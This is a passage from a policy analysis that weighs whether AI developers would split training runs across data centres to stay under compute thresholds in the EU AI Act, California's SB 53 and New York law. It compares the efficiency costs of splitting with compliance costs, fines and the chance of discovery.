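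A developer just above the threshold can also lawfully train a slightly smaller model instead. Suppose drift between the copies wastes 10% of a split run's operations. A split run of 1.1×10^25 operations then produces a model no better than a single-site run of 9.9×10^24, which stays below the threshold and needs no notice. For split runs up to that size, splitting gains the developer nothing, and the smaller single-site run is cheaper.

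This alternative doesn't work for larger runs, since nobody who wants a model trained with 10^26 operations would settle for a tenth of that. But at that scale, the efficiency lost by splitting costs far more than compliance. The financial case against splitting is therefore weakest for developers who train somewhat above 10^25 operations, sell in Europe and have no safety programme to build on.

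### What a penalty adds

In Europe, the maximum fine is so large that even a very small chance of paying it can cancel the saving. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum of 3% is $600 million. A 0.25% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which equals the whole saving in the middle case. In the high case, a 2.5% chance would cancel the saving.

Penalties under the state laws are much lower. A large developer that ignored SB 53 for a year might fail to produce six documents: a framework, a transparency report and four summaries of internal risk. In the table, each missing document counts as one violation and draws the maximum penalty, an assumption that a court might not accept.

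| Penalty | Amount | Chance that cancels a $1.5 million saving | Chance that cancels a $15 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| EU maximum, turnover below €500 million | €15 million (about $16 million) | 9% | 94% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not enough even if certain | Not enough even if certain |
| SB 53, six violations | $6 million | 25% | Not enough even if certain |
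| New York, six violations | $16 million | 9% | 94% |

A single SB 53 penalty costs less than complying with the law. At the $10 million maximum that the California Legislature dropped before passing the bill, a 15% chance of one penalty would have been enough to make compliance cheaper than risking the penalty. New York's law is harsher mainly because it sets higher fines for repeat violations. Its ban on large developers without a current disclosure statement could cost them far more than the fine.

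Most offenders would pay less than the European maximum, because the European Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Those factors would count heavily against a company that secretly split a run, and it would struggle to call the breach an oversight. Even a tenth of the maximum would be $60 million, and a 2.5% chance of paying that would cancel the $1.5 million saving.

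Losing access to the market could cost as much as a fine. If a quarter of a model's $1 billion in yearly revenue came from Europe, three months off the market there would cost $62.5 million in sales.

Nobody has published an estimate of the chance that a split run would be discovered, but many people would have to know about it. Suppose 20 engineers each have a 1% chance of reporting the run, independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. With a $60 million fine, the expected penalty would be about $11 million. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

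SB 53 makes it risky for a developer to retaliate against safety staff who report a violation. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order a temporary remedy early in the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins. These rules protect only safety staff, but a developer would struggle to hide a large secret run from all of them.

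There is a further problem for a developer that is willing to break the law. It could leave a single-site run unreported, which would be the same breach without the waste. Splitting is worth its price only if it lowers the chance of discovery by enough:

reduction in the chance of discovery × penalty > (1/η − 1) × K + E + D

With a $600 million fine and the central cost of $31.5 million, splitting would save money only if it lowered the chance of being fined by more than five percentage points. Under SB 53 alone, six violations would bring a $6 million penalty. Even the favourable split costs $7.8 million, so it would lose money even if it reduced the chance of that penalty from certainty to zero. Low penalties weaken the incentive to report, but they also leave little reason to spend millions on avoiding them.

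### Developers that already train across sites

The result changes for a developer that would have split the run anyway. It has already accepted the lost efficiency, hired the engineers and tested the links, so the inequality reduces to P < A + S, which leaves only the expected penalty to compare with the compliance cost.

This applies to some of the largest companies in the field, since Microsoft and Google have both invested in multi-site training. They also have the most to lose from a European fine, and authorities already know that they train frontier models. The 0.25% figure still holds for a company with $20 billion in turnover. Any temptation for such a developer would be to skip the report, and the number of its sites would make little difference to that choice.

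A company that has two connected sites but little experience using them together would avoid part of the engineering cost of splitting a run. If the run could have fit in one site, the company would still pay for the efficiency lost by splitting it.

### Laws that forbid or delay training

The figures so far assume that the law requires documents, tests and reports. If a law prohibited a run instead, A would be the value of the model rather than the cost of a compliance team.

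Suppose a law banned a model that would earn its developer $500 million in profit. After paying $19.4 million for engineers and a trial run, the developer could spend another $480 million on wasted chip time before losing money. By the same formula as before, it would break even at an efficiency of 0.22. That is far below the efficiency expected of a few large sites, so only the penalty and the chance of discovery would deter the developer.

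A long delay has a similar but weaker effect. If a permit took six months and the developer permanently lost $100 million in profit while waiting, it would break even at an efficiency of 0.63.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over slow links costs about three times as much as training at one site and does not consider this a substantial barrier. For the example run, a threefold cost would mean an extra $278 million. That is about 185 times the compliance cost in the middle case, so it would make no sense to pay it just to avoid reporting. But it is well below the $500 million at stake under the imagined ban, so it might not deter a developer from evading that ban.

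Most of the laws in force are closer to reporting rules than to prohibitions. The EU AI Act requires a risk assessment before release but no permit to start training, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow its own framework. Either could become more like a prohibition in a particular case. If a European evaluation found a serious danger, the Commission could restrict the model, and a developer that expected this would pay much more than $1.5 million to avoid the law. Lawmakers who want to move from reporting to prohibition therefore can't rely on the cost of splitting to deter developers, and would need better ways to verify who is training what.

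### Cheaper methods and cheaper chips

Better training methods would lower the first two terms of the inequality. At an efficiency of 0.99, the example run would waste $1.4 million, slightly less than the compliance cost in the middle case. If standard software also made multi-site training routine, the engineering cost might fall to a few hundred thousand dollars, and whether splitting is cheaper than reporting would again depend on the penalties.

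Reinforcement learning could bring this about sooner than progress in pre-training. According to Kryś and colleagues, it can involve 1,000 forward passes for each pass that updates the model, compared with one in pre-training. Sites therefore need to exchange weights less often. If half the example run's cost went to reinforcement learning at an efficiency of 0.99 and the other half to pre-training at 0.90, the lost efficiency would cost $8.4 million instead of $15.4 million.

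That is still more than five times the middle case, and the 0.99 is an assumption. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says in Transformer that researchers understand this kind of training less well.

Falling chip prices have a similar effect at a fixed threshold. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the chip time for 10^26 operations would cost about $19 million after five years, and a 10% loss would cost $2.1 million. A developer near the Californian threshold would then face roughly the same costs as one near the European threshold does today. Frontier runs would be far larger by then, so the developers affected would be smaller companies well behind the frontier.

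Lawmakers can respond by raising the threshold. Later versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted for falling training costs automatically, because they covered a foundation model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million. At the same rate of progress, the cost of the example run would have fallen below that amount after about a year. SB 53 has no cost test for training runs, although its heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

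### Does splitting undermine compute thresholds?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks split training will make compute thresholds less useful. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that they were already flawed. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, but a higher one misses efficient small models that can soon do what large ones did before. Training across many sites could also make a developer's total use of compute "less legible to the state".

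Ball's main example is a rule for identifying customers. SB 1047 would have required data centres to check the identity of anyone who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and the Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for cloud providers. An operator sees only what happens in its own facilities, so this type of rule can miss a run spread over several operators. The EU AI Act and SB 53 instead put the duty on the developer, who always knows the total compute used. Ball's argument is therefore stronger on how to detect a run than on who has to report it.

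He concedes that thresholds are adequate for keeping a government in touch with the few firms at the frontier, and he doesn't worry much about OpenAI or the other leading companies hiding their compute. He also lists what was unknown when he wrote, including how many sites a run could use, how far apart they could be, and whether different kinds of chips could work together. Google's later test with two generations of chips suggests that they can, at least for small models.

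Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. A government could track the chips those companies buy, wherever the chips end up. Cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute and could share that information with each other and the authorities.

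The example run supports the point about ownership. It needs 69.4 million chip-hours however many sites it uses, and four equal sites would still hold 25,000 chips each, all of which someone has to buy or rent. Transformer also argues that a split run would need huge amounts of fibre, and that people would easily notice it being built. This argument is now weaker, because low-communication training works over much slower links than conventional training does.

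Transformer cites the rush to build giant data centres as a sign that splitting a training run wastes a lot of efficiency. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since companies also prefer a single campus because it is simpler to run. The best measurements of training split across two sites show very little loss of efficiency.

Kryś and colleagues take a position between the two. They think work on checking customers and monitoring data centre workloads is moving too slowly to deal with runs split to escape oversight. But they stress that the methods for splitting runs don't reduce the compute a model needs. The largest companies can adopt any improvement as quickly as their smaller rivals, so they are likely to stay ahead, and controls on chip supply remain useful.

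These views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different developers. Heim and Pilz are most convincing about companies that sell frontier models, where ownership is concentrated and the European fine is large. Ball is more concerned about other developers, perhaps ones that sell nothing in Europe and have no public reputation to protect. For such a developer, P could be close to zero, but so could A, since a developer that means to ignore the law has no compliance team to save money on. Its reason for splitting would be S, the value of secrecy, which can't be estimated from staff costs. None of these writers describes a developer that has split a run to escape a threshold.
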